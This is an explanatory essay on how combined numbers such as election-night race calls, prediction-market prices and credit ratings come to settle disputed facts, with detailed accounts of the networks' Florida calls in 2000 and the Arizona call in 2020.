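# When automated aggregates become de facto arbiters of contested facts

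## How a combined number can settle a question of fact

An aggregate is a single output that a fixed procedure produces from many inputs, such as an election projection, a credit rating, a market price, a vote tally or an AI chatbot's answer. People often want to know a fact before the body responsible for deciding it has finished, and an aggregate is usually available first. If enough people treat the aggregate as final and act on it, it becomes a de facto arbiter, even though it has no legal authority to decide.

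The body with the authority to settle a disputed fact follows an official process, such as a vote count, a court case or a public inquiry. In American elections, the interval between people wanting an answer and the end of that process can last weeks. After polls close in November, the states work towards certification, the legal act by which election officials declare a result final, subject to recounts and court challenges. During the interval, news organisations publish race calls, which are declarations that a candidate has won, made by teams of analysts called decision desks. Decision desks have no legal power over the count, but candidates concede and foreign governments send congratulations based on their calls.

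Users of the social network X ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a photograph or quotation is genuine. No court or agency will ever rule on most of these questions, so a wrong answer stands until somebody disputes it.

### Forecast, report and resolution

An aggregate can be a forecast of what officials will find, a report of what has already happened, or a resolution, meaning a decision that triggers payments or other acts. A single election can produce all three. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. A contract that pays one dollar if a candidate wins might trade at 80 cents. That price is a forecast, which traders read as a roughly 80 percent chance of a win. The running total of counted ballots is a report. The exchange issues a resolution when it declares that the candidate has won and pays the contract holders.

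The distinction between a forecast, a report and a resolution matters when one of them appears to be wrong. If a forecaster gives each of several events an 80 percent chance, about one in five should not happen, so a single miss is little evidence against the forecaster. A report is wrong whenever it differs from what happened. A resolution triggers payments even if it is wrong, and reversing it means recovering money that people may already have spent.

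In practice, forecasts are sometimes worded as reports. When a broadcaster calls a race, it is making a forecast, but it announces that a candidate has won while officials are still counting. The American television networks did this in Florida on election night in 2000, then withdrew their calls. Viewers who hear only the announcement cannot tell how sure the analysts were.

Aggregates also differ in how much human judgment is applied between the inputs and the output. Some are fully automatic, such as the price an exchange's computers produce by matching orders, or the answer a chatbot's software generates. Others pass through a committee. Analysts at a rating agency vote on a credit rating after the models have run, and an election decision desk can refuse to call a race even when its model supports the call. A committee can catch an absurd input before it does harm, but its members can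 also be influenced by their own interests or by fear of being beaten by a competitor.

### Why averages are often right, and when they fail

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox at a livestock fair. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and by Galton's figures the butchered ox weighed 1,198. Most of the guesses were further off, but some were too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled in the combined figure.

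The mathematics of an average shows how far that cancellation can go. Suppose that *n* people estimate the same quantity and that each estimate equals the truth plus an error. The errors have a mean of zero and a variance of σ², so everyone is equally reliable and nobody leans systematically one way. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. To find the variance of the average, add up the *n* individual variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each of which equals ρσ², and divide by *n*²:

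[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

With 100 people whose errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance of the average is 0.01σ². If the correlation ρ is 0.3, the variance is σ²(0.3 + 0.7/100), or 0.307σ², about thirty times as large. Adding people barely helps, because only the term (1 − ρ)/*n* shrinks as the crowd grows. With 1,000 people, the variance is still 0.3007σ².

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Variance of the average of 100 estimates | Standard deviation | Number of independent estimates that would do as well |
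|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01σ² | 0.10σ | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.0595σ² | 0.24σ | about 17 |
| 0.3 | 0.307σ² | 0.55σ | about 3 |
| 1 | σ² | σ | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which a casual observer would never notice, reduces a hundred estimates to the worth of seventeen.

The same logic applies to the many disputed facts that have a yes-or-no answer. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If all 101 copy one person, the vote is unanimous but right only 60 percent of the time. Agreement is therefore weak evidence unless one knows where it came from. Five broadcasters that buy their figures from one supplier will agree whether the figures are right or wrong. A mistake that several apparently independent outlets repeat because they use the same data or model is a common-source error.

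The formula also assumes that the estimates do not share a bias. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the average is too high by that amount as well, however many estimates go into it. Counts of Covid-19 cases had this weakness. In *Our touching faith in numbers*, the historian of science Theodore Porter points out that the rules for registering sickness and death varied from town to town, that deaths could be recorded late at weekends, and that the number of diagnoses depended on the amount of testing. A national total of thousands of local figures still leaves out people who were not tested.

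### Why people accept the number

Few people who treat an aggregate as final have ever checked its record, so accuracy cannot be the whole reason they accept it. Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) explains the reliance on numbers as a response to distrust. In a small group whose members know one another, experts can rely on tacit skill and personal judgment. Strangers have less reason to accept that judgment, so experts who answer to a suspicious public bind themselves to explicit rules that should lead any two of them to the same result. Porter calls this mechanical objectivity.

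In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) associates reliance on numbers more with weak institutions than with strong ones. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead investors and that a professional ought to interpret them. Regulators wanted standard categories that needed no interpretation. The accountants largely lost, though a profession with more prestige might have kept its discretion.

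Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of his book, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone. Under a 1936 flood-control act, any new project could go ahead only if the Corps found that its benefits exceeded its costs. Spending on water projects rose steeply in the same years, and so did opposition to them. Electricity companies and railroads sent representatives to congressional hearings to question the Corps's sampling methods, traffic forecasts and interest rates. Porter writes that they rarely won, but made it very difficult for the Corps to defend its discretion.

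The Corps had its worst fight with another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation. The Corps was responsible for flood control and the Bureau for irrigation, and both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits was to determine which agency got the project. But each agency measured benefits its own way, and the two methods gave contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open dispute lasted more than a decade. The eventual remedy was a uniform method, applied by academic economists. Porter describes the influence they gained as "grounded in a presumption of impotence," meaning that others let them near the decision because the rules seemed to leave no room for their own preferences.

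A broadcaster or social media company is in a similar position. It has no mandate to decide who won an election or whether a rumour is true, and many in its audience are ready to suspect it of taking sides. Citing a procedure is a safer reply to that suspicion than citing anyone's opinion. But the Kings River dispute also shows that this reply is fragile, because a number could settle the argument only while there was one accepted way of calculating it.

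Inputs must be put on one scale before anyone can combine them. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens call this commensuration, the comparison of different things according to a common metric. In one of their examples, faculty at a liberal arts college received unexpectedly generous raises, and some offered to share the money with lower-paid staff. The administrators refused because magazines that rank colleges count faculty salaries, but not staff pay, as a measure of quality. An election projection similarly converts interviews with voters, partial counts and the results of past elections into one probability, and someone who sees only the probability cannot tell which input affected it most.

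The scale rests on choices about what to count. Alain Desrosières's *Statistics and Social Critique* (2014) draws its examples from French official statistics, including the unemployment rate. France long had two sources for this rate, a sample survey and the national employment office's register. The survey used an international definition, which counts people as unemployed if they have no work, are actively looking for it and are immediately available. The sources left room for argument over whether one hour of work a week is a job, whether a person who is ill counts as available, and which of the register's eight or more categories belong in the total.

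Experts considered the register poor in quality, but it produced a figure every month, while the survey was yearly and later quarterly. Desrosières calls the monthly rhythm a decisive advantage with politicians and the press. As a result, the survey's better figure did not displace the register's, even though both came from public bodies.

In the spring of 2007, a group of French researchers and activists argued that it was futile to search for one real unemployment number. They proposed a wider count that would include people with inadequate work. Desrosières thought the idea too bold for the debate at the time and judged that the group lacked the scientific, political and administrative allies it needed. He accepted that unemployment exists, but argued that people can define and count it in several defensible ways and that the choice among them has political meaning. An aggregate can therefore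 be arithmetically correct and still measure something other than what its readers have in mind.

### When the number changes the fact

Espeland and another sociologist, Michael Sauder, use the term "reactivity" for the way people alter their behaviour because somebody is measuring, ranking or forecasting it. They studied American law schools after the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began to rank them. Schools moved money towards whatever the ranking counted. Some gave their own jobless graduates temporary posts so that they would count as employed. Some steered applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes, whose students the ranking formula left out. A school's previous rank could also affect its next one, because the ranking relied partly on a survey of reputation, and people who knew little about a school could grade it by its previous rank.

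Performativity is a related but stronger idea: the power of a model or statement to help bring about what it describes. The philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the word "performative" for utterances that do something instead of describing it, such as the "I do" of a wedding. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied the idea to financial models, using option pricing as his case. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset, such as a share, at a fixed price within a set time. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a way to calculate what that right should cost.

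Traders at many option markets came to carry printed sheets of the model's prices, and Black himself sold some of these sheets, according to Mobilibus's (2009) review of MacKenzie's book *An Engine, Not a Camera*. Traders had a reason to sell an option when its market price was above the price on the sheet, and to buy it when its market price was below. Each such trade pushed the market price towards the price on the sheet. Between 1976 and 1987, the model fitted market prices extremely well.

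MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argue in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), a history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange, that the theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, and because traders used it to look for mispriced options. In their account, it had not uncovered a pattern that was already there. The close fit lasted until the stock market crash of October 1987. Investors then revised their models, according to the summary of the research in Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*.

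The sociologist Kieran Healy (2006) notes in *MacKenzie's Engine* that MacKenzie rejects as a "crude claim" the idea that any number comes true if important people believe it. Healy also warns that saying people "perform" the economy is always true and not very interesting, because every market consists of things people do. The cases worth attention lie between these two claims, where the use of a model moved prices closer to its predictions than they would otherwise have been.

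Using a model can also undermine its own assumptions, an effect MacKenzie and Bamford name in their paper *Counterperformativity*. MacKenzie's example is portfolio insurance, a strategy derived from option theory that required investors to sell as prices fell. The theory assumed that prices move smoothly. In October 1987, heavy selling by portfolio insurers added to a fall so abrupt that the assumption no longer held, although economists disagree about how much of the crash the strategy caused.

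How far these effects reach depends on the kind of fact in dispute. Once the polls have closed, a projection cannot change the ballots, but it can affect whether the losing candidate concedes or asks for a recount, and so how closely anyone examines them. A borrower's solvency is less fixed, because it depends partly on what lenders believe. If a poor rating leads them to charge more interest, the borrower becomes more likely to default, which would make the rating look accurate. That apparent accuracy is poor evidence that the rating was right to begin with.

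### The case for numbers over officials

None of this makes official discretion the better choice. Porter, whose work critics of quantification often cite, uses income tax to show why. A state could ask citizens to pay their fair share, but they would dwell on their hardships and what they had already given to society. It could instead let experts decide what each person owes, and Porter concedes that they might do a better job than the rules. But assessments would differ sharply from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect the authorities of abusing their power. People accept the tax code, though it is tedious and full of loopholes, because the alternatives are worse.

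Porter makes a similar point about welfare in an interview (Porter and Florin, *The Greatest Number*). Officials who hand out benefits according to their own sense of need may favour the people whose suffering is close to them. Applicants whom others see as different do especially badly, even if nobody intends it. Following strict rules, in Porter's words, "enforces a kind of equality". He also thinks that professional discretion can temper the rules. Decision desks work in roughly this way, with a model supplying the estimate and people able to hold back the call.

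People without power can use numbers too. Desrosières takes up Porter's description of statistics as a tool of weakness. Critics need figures to make an injustice visible, while established groups seldom need them because their position seems natural to everyone. Marx and Engels used the manufacturing statistics of their day against capitalism, and German trade unions organised large surveys of pay and employment. Until the 1980s, France's largest union federation published its own price index to rival the official one. Outsiders who can produce a competing figure can challenge the state on a point of fact. Such a challenge is much harder if the state's only evidence is an official's judgment.

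Officials can also be slow, partisan or dishonest. The Kings River dispute went on for more than ten years. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and, Porter writes, generally did not check its calculations very closely. During the pandemic, President Donald Trump realised that less testing would lower the measured number of Covid-19 cases and, Porter writes, did not try to hide the motive. An independent estimate is valuable in such cases because officials do not control it.

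This defence is strongest where the rule is public and outsiders can repeat the calculation. A price index comes close to that standard because its critics can see the basket of goods and the weights, and can publish a different index if they disagree. A chatbot's answer is much further from it. The program may be the same for everyone, but users cannot trace an answer to the text that shaped it, and the same question can get a different reply an hour later. The answer may still be correct, and it looks impersonal in the way Porter describes, but it lacks the rules that would let a sceptic check it.

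## Election-night calls: Florida in 2000 and Arizona in 2020

On election night in November 2000, American television networks twice announced a winner in Florida and later retracted both calls. The state's 25 electoral votes decided the presidency between George W. Bush and Al Gore, and the official process there lasted until mid-December. Twenty years later, Fox News and the Associated Press (AP), a news cooperative that serves thousands of newspapers and broadcasters, called Arizona for Joe Biden days before most of their competitors did. Biden won the state, but by a far narrower margin than the analysts had expected.

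The Florida errors are unusually well documented because Congress questioned the people responsible under oath. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing transcript, *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001), includes testimony from the heads of AP and five network news divisions, and from a statistician whose team had reviewed the errors.

### How a decision desk makes a call

A decision desk works from three kinds of evidence, and the least reliable, the exit poll, comes first. On election day, interviewers stand outside a sample of polling places and ask people who have just voted to fill in a questionnaire. Once voting ends, reporters phone in the counted votes from sample precincts, small voting districts that statisticians have chosen to represent the whole state. County totals come in through the rest of the night and gradually replace the estimates.

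In 2000 the networks got all of this from Voter News Service (VNS), which they and AP owned jointly. Shepard (2001) reports in *How They Blew It*, a reconstruction of the night for the *American Journalism Review*, that VNS interviewers in Florida questioned 4,356 voters at 45 precincts, while other staff covered 120 sample precincts and all 67 county election offices.

The models use an earlier election to scale the sample up to the whole state. In the simplest version, if a party wins 10 percent more votes in the sample precincts than it won there in that election, the model multiplies the party's old statewide total by 1.1. The estimate therefore depends on which earlier election the model uses. Exit polls miss everyone who voted by post or before election day, so the desk has to estimate their number and preferences separately, from telephone surveys or past results.

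The models estimate the margin between the two leading candidates and its standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true margin because of chance in sampling. Analysts divide the margin by the standard error. For Florida, VNS wanted a ratio of at least 2.6. If the errors follow a bell curve and the standard error is right, a candidate with a ratio of 2.6 is ahead about 99.5 percent of the time. A desk that made 100 calls per election at exactly that threshold would expect about one wrong call every two elections.

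People still have to approve the call. ABC divided the states among three two-person teams, and both members had to agree. Their checklist, which ABC gave to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, included the gap between exit polls and counted votes in the same precincts, the likely number of absentee ballots, and the places that had yet to report. The last item was the share of the remaining votes that the trailing candidate would need to win.

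### The arithmetic of a late count

Suppose that a candidate is *d* votes behind with *r* votes left to count, and wins a share *s* of them. With only two candidates, the opponent wins 1 − *s*, so the trailing candidate gains *sr* − (1 − *s*)*r* votes, which equals (2*s* − 1)*r*. To draw level, that gain has to equal *d*:

(2*s* − 1)*r* = *d*, and so *s* = 1/2 + *d*/(2*r*)

A candidate who is 50,000 votes behind with 80,000 left to count needs 81.25 percent of the remaining votes (1/2 + 50,000/160,000), a share that hardly any county gives a candidate. If 400,000 votes are left, the same candidate needs only 56.25 percent, which is an ordinary result in a city that favors the candidate.

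The weak point is *r*, because officials report how many precincts they have counted, and a desk has to use its turnout estimates to work out how many votes are still missing. It also needs to know where those votes are, since a required share of 60 percent may be likely in one county but out of reach in another.

### The call for Gore

Polls in most of Florida closed at 7 p.m. Eastern time. Polls in the Panhandle, a strip in the west of the state that is in the Central time zone, closed an hour later. By about 7:45 the exit poll showed Gore ahead by 6.6 percentage points. The model's estimate of his lead was 5.4 points after votes from some sample precincts were added, and the ratio was 3.2, well above the threshold.

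NBC called Florida for Gore at 7:49, CBS at 7:50, Fox at 7:52, AP at 7:53 and CNN at 7:55, according to Shepard. ABC's television network followed at 8:02, against the advice of at least three of its own analysts. One of them, the political scientist Christopher Achen, had spent four days studying how VNS misjudged a New Hampshire Senate race in 1996 and had devised a rule of thumb to avoid repeating the error. He put the chance of a Gore win closer to 85 percent than 99. A lead of 5.4 points that is 3.2 times its standard error implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. At 85 percent certainty, the same lead would imply a standard error of about 5 points, three times as large.

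Achen's doubts fit the later findings of the Research Triangle Institute, a non-profit research organisation that VNS had hired to review its methods. Paul Biemer of the institute told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the uncertainty shown on the decision screens left out important sources of error, including the absentee vote. An analyst who read the screen correctly could therefore still be far too confident.

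ABC's own review traced the mistake to three inputs:

- The exit-poll estimate overstated Gore's lead. VNS normally caught such errors by comparing the poll with counted votes from the same precincts, but the first few precincts to report were untypical. They made it look as if the poll had understated his lead.
- VNS used a rough estimate of Florida's absentee vote, although it had paid for telephone surveys of absentee voters in three western states. The real absentee vote was larger than the estimate and somewhat better for Bush.
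- The model compared the new results with the 1998 election for governor. Had it used the 1996 presidential election, VNS would not have made the call.

The accounts differ on how much each factor contributed to the error. Soon after the election, the editorial director of VNS called the absentee vote the biggest problem in the model. The Los Angeles Times' *Absentee Vote Did It for Bush* (2001) reports that one Florida voter in eight voted absentee in 2000, up from one in eleven in 1996. But absentee ballots could not have caused the whole error. Even if the model had ignored them, Bush would have needed a lead of about 38 points among absentee voters to cancel a 5.4-point deficit among everyone else. The director of VNS testified that no single factor would have caused the wrong call, and ABC concluded that it probably would not have made the call if any one of the three had been missing.

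The call for Gore began to look doubtful within the hour, as county totals came in. At 9:07 somebody entered Gore's vote in Duval County as 43,023 instead of 4,302. (Shepard attributes the error to a VNS operator, while AP's president blamed county officials.) Kenneth Goldstein, another ABC analyst, noticed that the same batch of results helped a Republican in the Senate race and a Democrat in the presidential race, which made no sense. The error came too late to have caused the call, but AP's president testified that it delayed the retraction. CBS retracted the call at 9:54, AP at 9:59 and VNS at 10:16.

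### The call for Bush

By 2 a.m. it was clear that Florida would decide the presidency. At 2:05 Bush's lead in the Voter News Service (VNS) count was 29,386. Five minutes later it was 51,433, and the screens showed only 179,713 votes left to count. Fox declared Bush the winner at 2:16. NBC and CBS followed at 2:17, CNN at 2:18 and ABC at 2:20.

Both numbers on the screen were badly wrong. In Volusia County, a faulty memory card had subtracted about 16,000 votes from Gore's total in a precinct where 219 people had voted. Shepard reports that county officials found the fault at 1:24, yet VNS entered the false figures at 2:08. VNS required a manager to approve any drop that large, but nobody stopped this one. AP's president estimated that the error added 20,000 votes to Bush's statewide lead. VNS had also underestimated turnout, so about twice as many votes remained to be counted as its screens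 showed.

Putting these figures into the formula shows what each error did:

| Figures used | Bush's lead | Votes left | Share Gore needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNS screens at 2:10 a.m. | 51,433 | 179,713 | 64.3% |
| Volusia error corrected | about 31,400 | 179,713 | 58.7% |
| Votes left corrected | 51,433 | about 359,400 | 57.2% |
| Both corrected | about 31,400 | about 359,400 | 54.4% |

The networks used a figure of about 63 percent, slightly lower than the formula's 64.3 percent. That difference is expected if around 2 percent of the remaining votes were going to minor candidates.

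Warren Mitofsky, who had pioneered exit polling and ran the desk that CBS and CNN shared, thought the call was easy. "You can't make up 50,000 out of 180,000," he later said, in an account that Carolina Data Desk reproduces. That would have been a good bet in most states, but many of the missing votes were in Broward and Palm Beach, large Democratic counties where Gore finished with about 67 and 62 percent, so the call was risky even on the false figures. According to the same account, the VNS model was correctly predicting that Bush's lead would shrink by about 30,000. Subtracting that from his true lead would have pointed to a tie.

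AP did not make the second call. Its own reporters in county election offices were phoning in results faster than VNS was. The Volusia error affected AP's count too, but its editors could see that Bush's lead was shrinking. The table of results that AP gave to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce shows a lead of 56,486 at 2:02 a.m., 30,513 at 2:16 and 15,359 at 2:22. Newspapers on deadline phoned AP's offices to ask why it had not named a winner. At 3:11 it warned editors that the votes still to come from Broward and Palm Beach could change the result, and a minute later the lead was down to 1,680.

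By then Gore had acted on the networks' call. He phoned Bush to concede and set out to speak publicly to his supporters in Nashville. As Bush's lead shrank, Gore phoned again to withdraw the concession, and around 4 a.m. the networks began to list Florida as undecided again. A private phone call has no legal force, so withdrawing the concession had no legal consequence for Gore. The US Supreme Court ended the recount in December, and Bush's final official margin was 537 votes.

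How much the false call harmed Gore is still a matter of opinion. John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the committee, said that it had made Bush look like the winner and Gore like a spoiler during the recount. Andrew Heyward, the president of CBS News, replied that the country would have had the same five-week dispute if no network had called Florida. Heyward was surely right, because the vote was so close, but he did not address Dingell's complaint about how the public saw the two men during the dispute.

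### One source behind five networks

The five networks' agreement at 2:20 a.m. was very weak evidence that their call was right, because all five had used the same VNS figures. CBS and CNN had also used the same analysts.

The networks each ran their own exit polls in the 1980s. To save money, they set up a joint operation in 1990, which was expected to save each of them $9 million over four years. In 1993 it merged with their shared vote-counting service to form VNS. Philip Meyer, a specialist in the use of statistics in journalism, had warned in 1991 that if the pool made a mistake, there would be no other exit poll to check it against. The separate polls in 1988 had sometimes given different answers, which embarrassed the networks. Meyer thought the disagreement was useful because it reminded people how delicate the polls were.

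The error came from a shared source. Achen estimated that the Gore call had an 85 percent chance of being correct. At that rate, five desks with independent evidence would all be wrong about once in 13,000 such nights, while five desks that read the same data in the same way would all be wrong about once in seven.

Viewers could not tell which case they were looking at. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's study of the broadcasts, *The Voter News Service and the 2000 Election Night Calls*, found that the networks mostly did not mention their common supplier, which gave the impression that five organisations were making identical calls from separate research. The networks also explained poorly how they made the calls and how little a predictive model can do in a very close election.

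The desks also influenced one another. *TV News Badly Embarrassed by Bad Calls* (Los Angeles Times, 2000), reported from CNN's control room, describes someone shouting at 2:17 that MSNBC had called the race. Executives searched the Florida data, and a minute later CNN called it too. ABC's president, David Westin, told Congress that an analyst feels great pressure when four competitors have named the next president and his own network has not. A panel of journalists commissioned by CNN saw little sense in the networks competing over the timing of calls, which encouraged mistakes, when they no longer competed in gathering information, which might have exposed a mistake.

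Some Republicans suspected political bias. The committee's staff found that VNS exit polls had overestimated Gore's vote in 34 states and Bush's in 15. Neither the committee nor the outside reviewers found evidence that this was deliberate. About half of the voters whom interviewers approached in 2000 took part, down from 60 percent in 1992, and Democrats may have been more willing to answer. The second Florida call raised suspicion of bias toward Bush, whose first cousin, John Ellis, led Fox's desk. Fox replied that all four members of the desk had to agree. The data on the shared screens are enough to explain the call, since three other desks made the same call within four minutes.

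### Do early calls keep people from voting?

In 2000, NBC called Florida for Gore while people in the Panhandle could still vote. The Panhandle leans Republican, and Republicans said the early call had hurt them. Democrats had made the same complaint in 1980, when NBC declared Ronald Reagan president at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, with polls in the West still open. They said this had lost them seats in Congress.

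The largest estimates of the damage are hard to believe. A reader's comment on the economics blog Econlib (2008) quotes one from the Committee for Honest Politics, a watchdog group with Republican founders. The group claimed that false information from the networks had discouraged 54 people from voting at each of 361 polling places, or about 19,500 people. Some 6 million people voted in Florida, and about 5 percent of its polling places were in the later time zone, which suggests roughly 300,000 voters there. If they came at an even rate over a 12-hour day, about 25,000 would have voted in the last hour and about 4,200 in the last ten minutes. The group's figure would mean that nearly four in five of the people expected in the last hour stayed at home.

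Two academics made very different estimates of how many votes Bush lost because of the call. The economist John Lott compared turnout in the Panhandle counties with turnout in the rest of Florida over several elections, and estimated that Bush had lost at least 10,000 votes. The political scientist Henry Brady started with the people who could still have voted when the call came, subtracted those who had not heard it and those who would have voted anyway, and estimated that Bush had probably lost between 28 and 56 votes.

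Lott used real turnout figures, but his method can't separate the networks' effect from anything else that was unusual about those counties in 2000. Brady had to guess how many people heard the call, but his limit on how many people it could have discouraged is hard to dispute. Lott's supporters can reply that some broadcasters had implied from 7 p.m. that voting was over across the state, which would widen the period from ten minutes to an hour. Assuming an even rate of voting, a loss of 10,000 would still require two in five of that hour's voters to have given up.

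A 2005 reform in France allows a cleaner test. Until then, voters in some French overseas territories, such as Martinique and Guadeloupe, voted after mainland exit polls had made the result public. The reform moved their vote to the day before the mainland's. Rebecca Morton and three co-authors (2015) compared the change in turnout in these territories with the change in places where the order of voting had stayed the same. They estimated that knowing the result reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. They also found that it made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner.

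That effect is large, and it makes it hard to argue that early results never matter, but it does not transfer directly to the Panhandle. The French voters knew who would be president, and many had hours to decide not to vote. Floridians heard a projection for one state a few minutes before their polls closed, while the national result was still open. The American case closest to the French one is the West Coast in 1980.

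### What the networks changed

Nine days after the 2000 election, the Pew Research Center found that 87 percent of Americans wanted the networks to stop predicting winners before officials had counted the votes. The networks agreed only to wait until all the polls in a state had closed, and Congress had little power to make them do more because the Constitution protects the press. CBS, NBC and CNN had promised for years to put accuracy before speed, so the reforms that changed what analysts could see or do are more interesting than new promises.

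CNN decided not to call any state with a margin below 1 percent, even if officials had counted every ballot. Bush's 51,433-vote lead was about 0.9 percent of the Florida vote, so the rule would have narrowly prevented the second call. CNN also promised to pay for a second source of precinct results in the closest states, and to rely on exit polls alone only where they showed a large lead. It calculated that its new standards would have delayed calls in ten states by at least half an hour.

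ABC promised to shield its analysts from other networks' broadcasts, while CBS planned to move its desk into the studio, next to its reporters. The two plans are compatible, because analysts learn nothing from a competitor's call based on the same data but can learn a great deal from news of a counting problem in Volusia County. According to CBS News' *Election Night*, a summary of the network's 87-page review, CBS also resolved to check other sources of vote totals and to tell viewers how it made its calls. Next TV's *Coulda, shoulda* reports that Kathleen Hall Jamieson of the University of Pennsylvania, who worked on the review, named overconfidence in the system as the underlying problem.

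VNS tried to rebuild its computer system in time for the 2002 congressional elections, but the exit-poll part failed on election night. VNS's owners closed it in January 2003 and replaced it with the National Election Pool, which hired outside firms, including Mitofsky's company, to run the exit polls. The Shorenstein Center (2004) warned journalists that the 2004 presidential election would be the first live test of the new procedures. Early exit polls leaked on the afternoon of the election and wrongly suggested momentum for the Democrat, John Kerry. The networks held back this time, and AJR reports that critics praised them for it.

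The networks still in the pool, ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC, get both exit polls and vote counts from one firm, Edison Research, according to Axios' *How media decision desks declare history* (2024). AP and Fox left the pool in 2017 and developed a different survey with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. AP also kept its own vote count. The United States now has two main systems, where in 2000 it had one and part of a second, and an error in either has a fair chance of showing up as a disagreement between them.

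AP, which also supplies election data to the prediction exchange Kalshi, declares a winner only when its analysts are satisfied that the trailing candidates have no path to victory. In terms of the formula, they ask whether the required share *s* is higher than the remaining ballots could plausibly yield. This test focuses attention on the uncounted votes, which the networks misjudged at 2:16 a.m. But "no path" is still a judgment, and it is only as reliable as the estimates of how many ballots are left and who cast them.

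### Arizona in 2020

Fox called Arizona for Biden late on election night, when he was 8.5 points ahead with an estimated 73 percent of the vote counted. AP made the same call a few hours later. ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC waited until nine days after the election.

The formula shows why Fox thought the lead was safe. Biden led by 8.5 percent of the 73 percent already counted, or about 6.2 percent of the whole expected vote. To catch up, Donald Trump needed 1/2 + 6.2/54, or about 61 percent, of the remaining 27 percent. Fox's analysts had little reason to expect that from pre-election data. He won 59 percent of the remaining vote, Axios reports, and lost the state by 10,457 votes, or 0.3 percentage points.

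The Arizona call was correct, but that does not prove it was sound. A desk that waits for 99.5 percent certainty should rarely make a call that comes so close to being wrong. CNN's old rule against calling races within 1 percent would not have helped, because the margin on the screen was 8.5 points. The difficulty was that many of the remaining ballots were postal votes handed in at the last moment, and in 2020, in county after county, those voters favoured Trump much more strongly than earlier postal voters had.

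Fox's and AP's calls of Arizona were not independent, because both used the same survey and Fox relied on AP's vote count. AP had several more hours of results when it made its call, so its agreement added some evidence, but less than a second independent call would have. The four networks that waited were using other data, and their waiting was a public sign that the evidence was less clear than Fox's call implied. In 2000, the only similar sign viewers had was AP's refusal to join the networks' call.

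### The presidency and the transition

Trump falsely declared victory in the early hours of 4 November, with millions of ballots uncounted. The news organisations did not call the presidency until 7 November, when they projected within minutes of one another that Biden had won Pennsylvania. The disagreement over Arizona did not affect the timing, because Biden had 253 electoral votes without Arizona's 11, and Pennsylvania's 20 took him past the 270 he needed.

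Foreign leaders congratulated Joe Biden the weekend the media called the 2020 election for him, but the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and supplies, had to decide for itself whether to follow the call. Under a 1963 law, the agency's head released money and office space to the incoming president's team once the "apparent successful candidates" were known, but the law did not define that phrase. In most elections the agency could act on the media's calls and the loser's concession. In 2020 Donald Trump did not concede, and the administrator, Emily Murphy, waited until 23 November, 16 days after the call. By then several disputed states had certified their results or were about to.

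Many voters did not accept the call either. A Monmouth University poll in mid-November found that 32 percent of Americans, and about three quarters of Trump's voters, believed Biden had won only through fraud. Dozens of failed lawsuits did little to change this, and on 6 January 2021 a crowd of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol while Congress was counting the electoral votes. The calls of 2020 were more accurate than those of 2000 but did far less to settle the dispute. Gore had been ready to concede in 2000 because of a false call. Trump's supporters trusted Fox, but its Arizona call mainly made them angry with the network.

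Congress responded in December 2022 with two linked laws. The Electoral Count Reform Act covers the final count. The vice president presides over it in a purely ceremonial role and cannot reject votes. An objection to a state's votes now needs the support of one fifth of each chamber, where previously one senator and one representative were enough. Each state must certify its electors by a fixed date, and the act speeds up court review of disputes. It also removed an old provision that might have let a state legislature choose electors after declaring that the election had failed.

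The Presidential Transition Improvement Act removed most of the discretion Murphy had used. If more than one candidate has not conceded within five days of the election, the agency must give each of them transition support until state certifications and any court cases make the winner clear. A loser who refuses to concede can no longer delay the winner's preparations. The law gives race calls no formal role, but they still matter indirectly, because few states have certified results within five days and a candidate who concedes by then is usually relying on the decision desks.

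## Credit ratings and the mortgage securities crisis

Credit ratings, unlike election race calls, had a formal role in American law for much of the twentieth century. A credit rating is a private company's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. US regulators used these grades to decide which bonds a bank could own and how much capital it had to hold against them. When the rating agencies misjudged securities built from American home loans, many investors holding those securities could not simply ignore the grades.

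A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and it may run for 30 years. Nobody knows for certain whether it was safe until the borrower makes the last payment or defaults by missing one. Until then, investors have to rely on forecasts, and the wait is far longer than for an election result.

### What a rating claims and who pays for it

Standard and Poor's (S&P), the largest agency, grades debt from AAA down to D, which means the borrower has defaulted. Bonds rated BBB− or higher count as investment grade, and the rest as speculative, or junk. Moody's, its main rival, has a similar scale. S&P's grade mainly reflects the chance of default, while Moody's also reflects how much investors would lose. A reader cannot tell from either agency's grade alone how often such bonds should default. The agencies call their ratings opinions. In a disclaimer that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations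 reprinted in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), S&P told users that they "should not rely on any credit rating" when investing.

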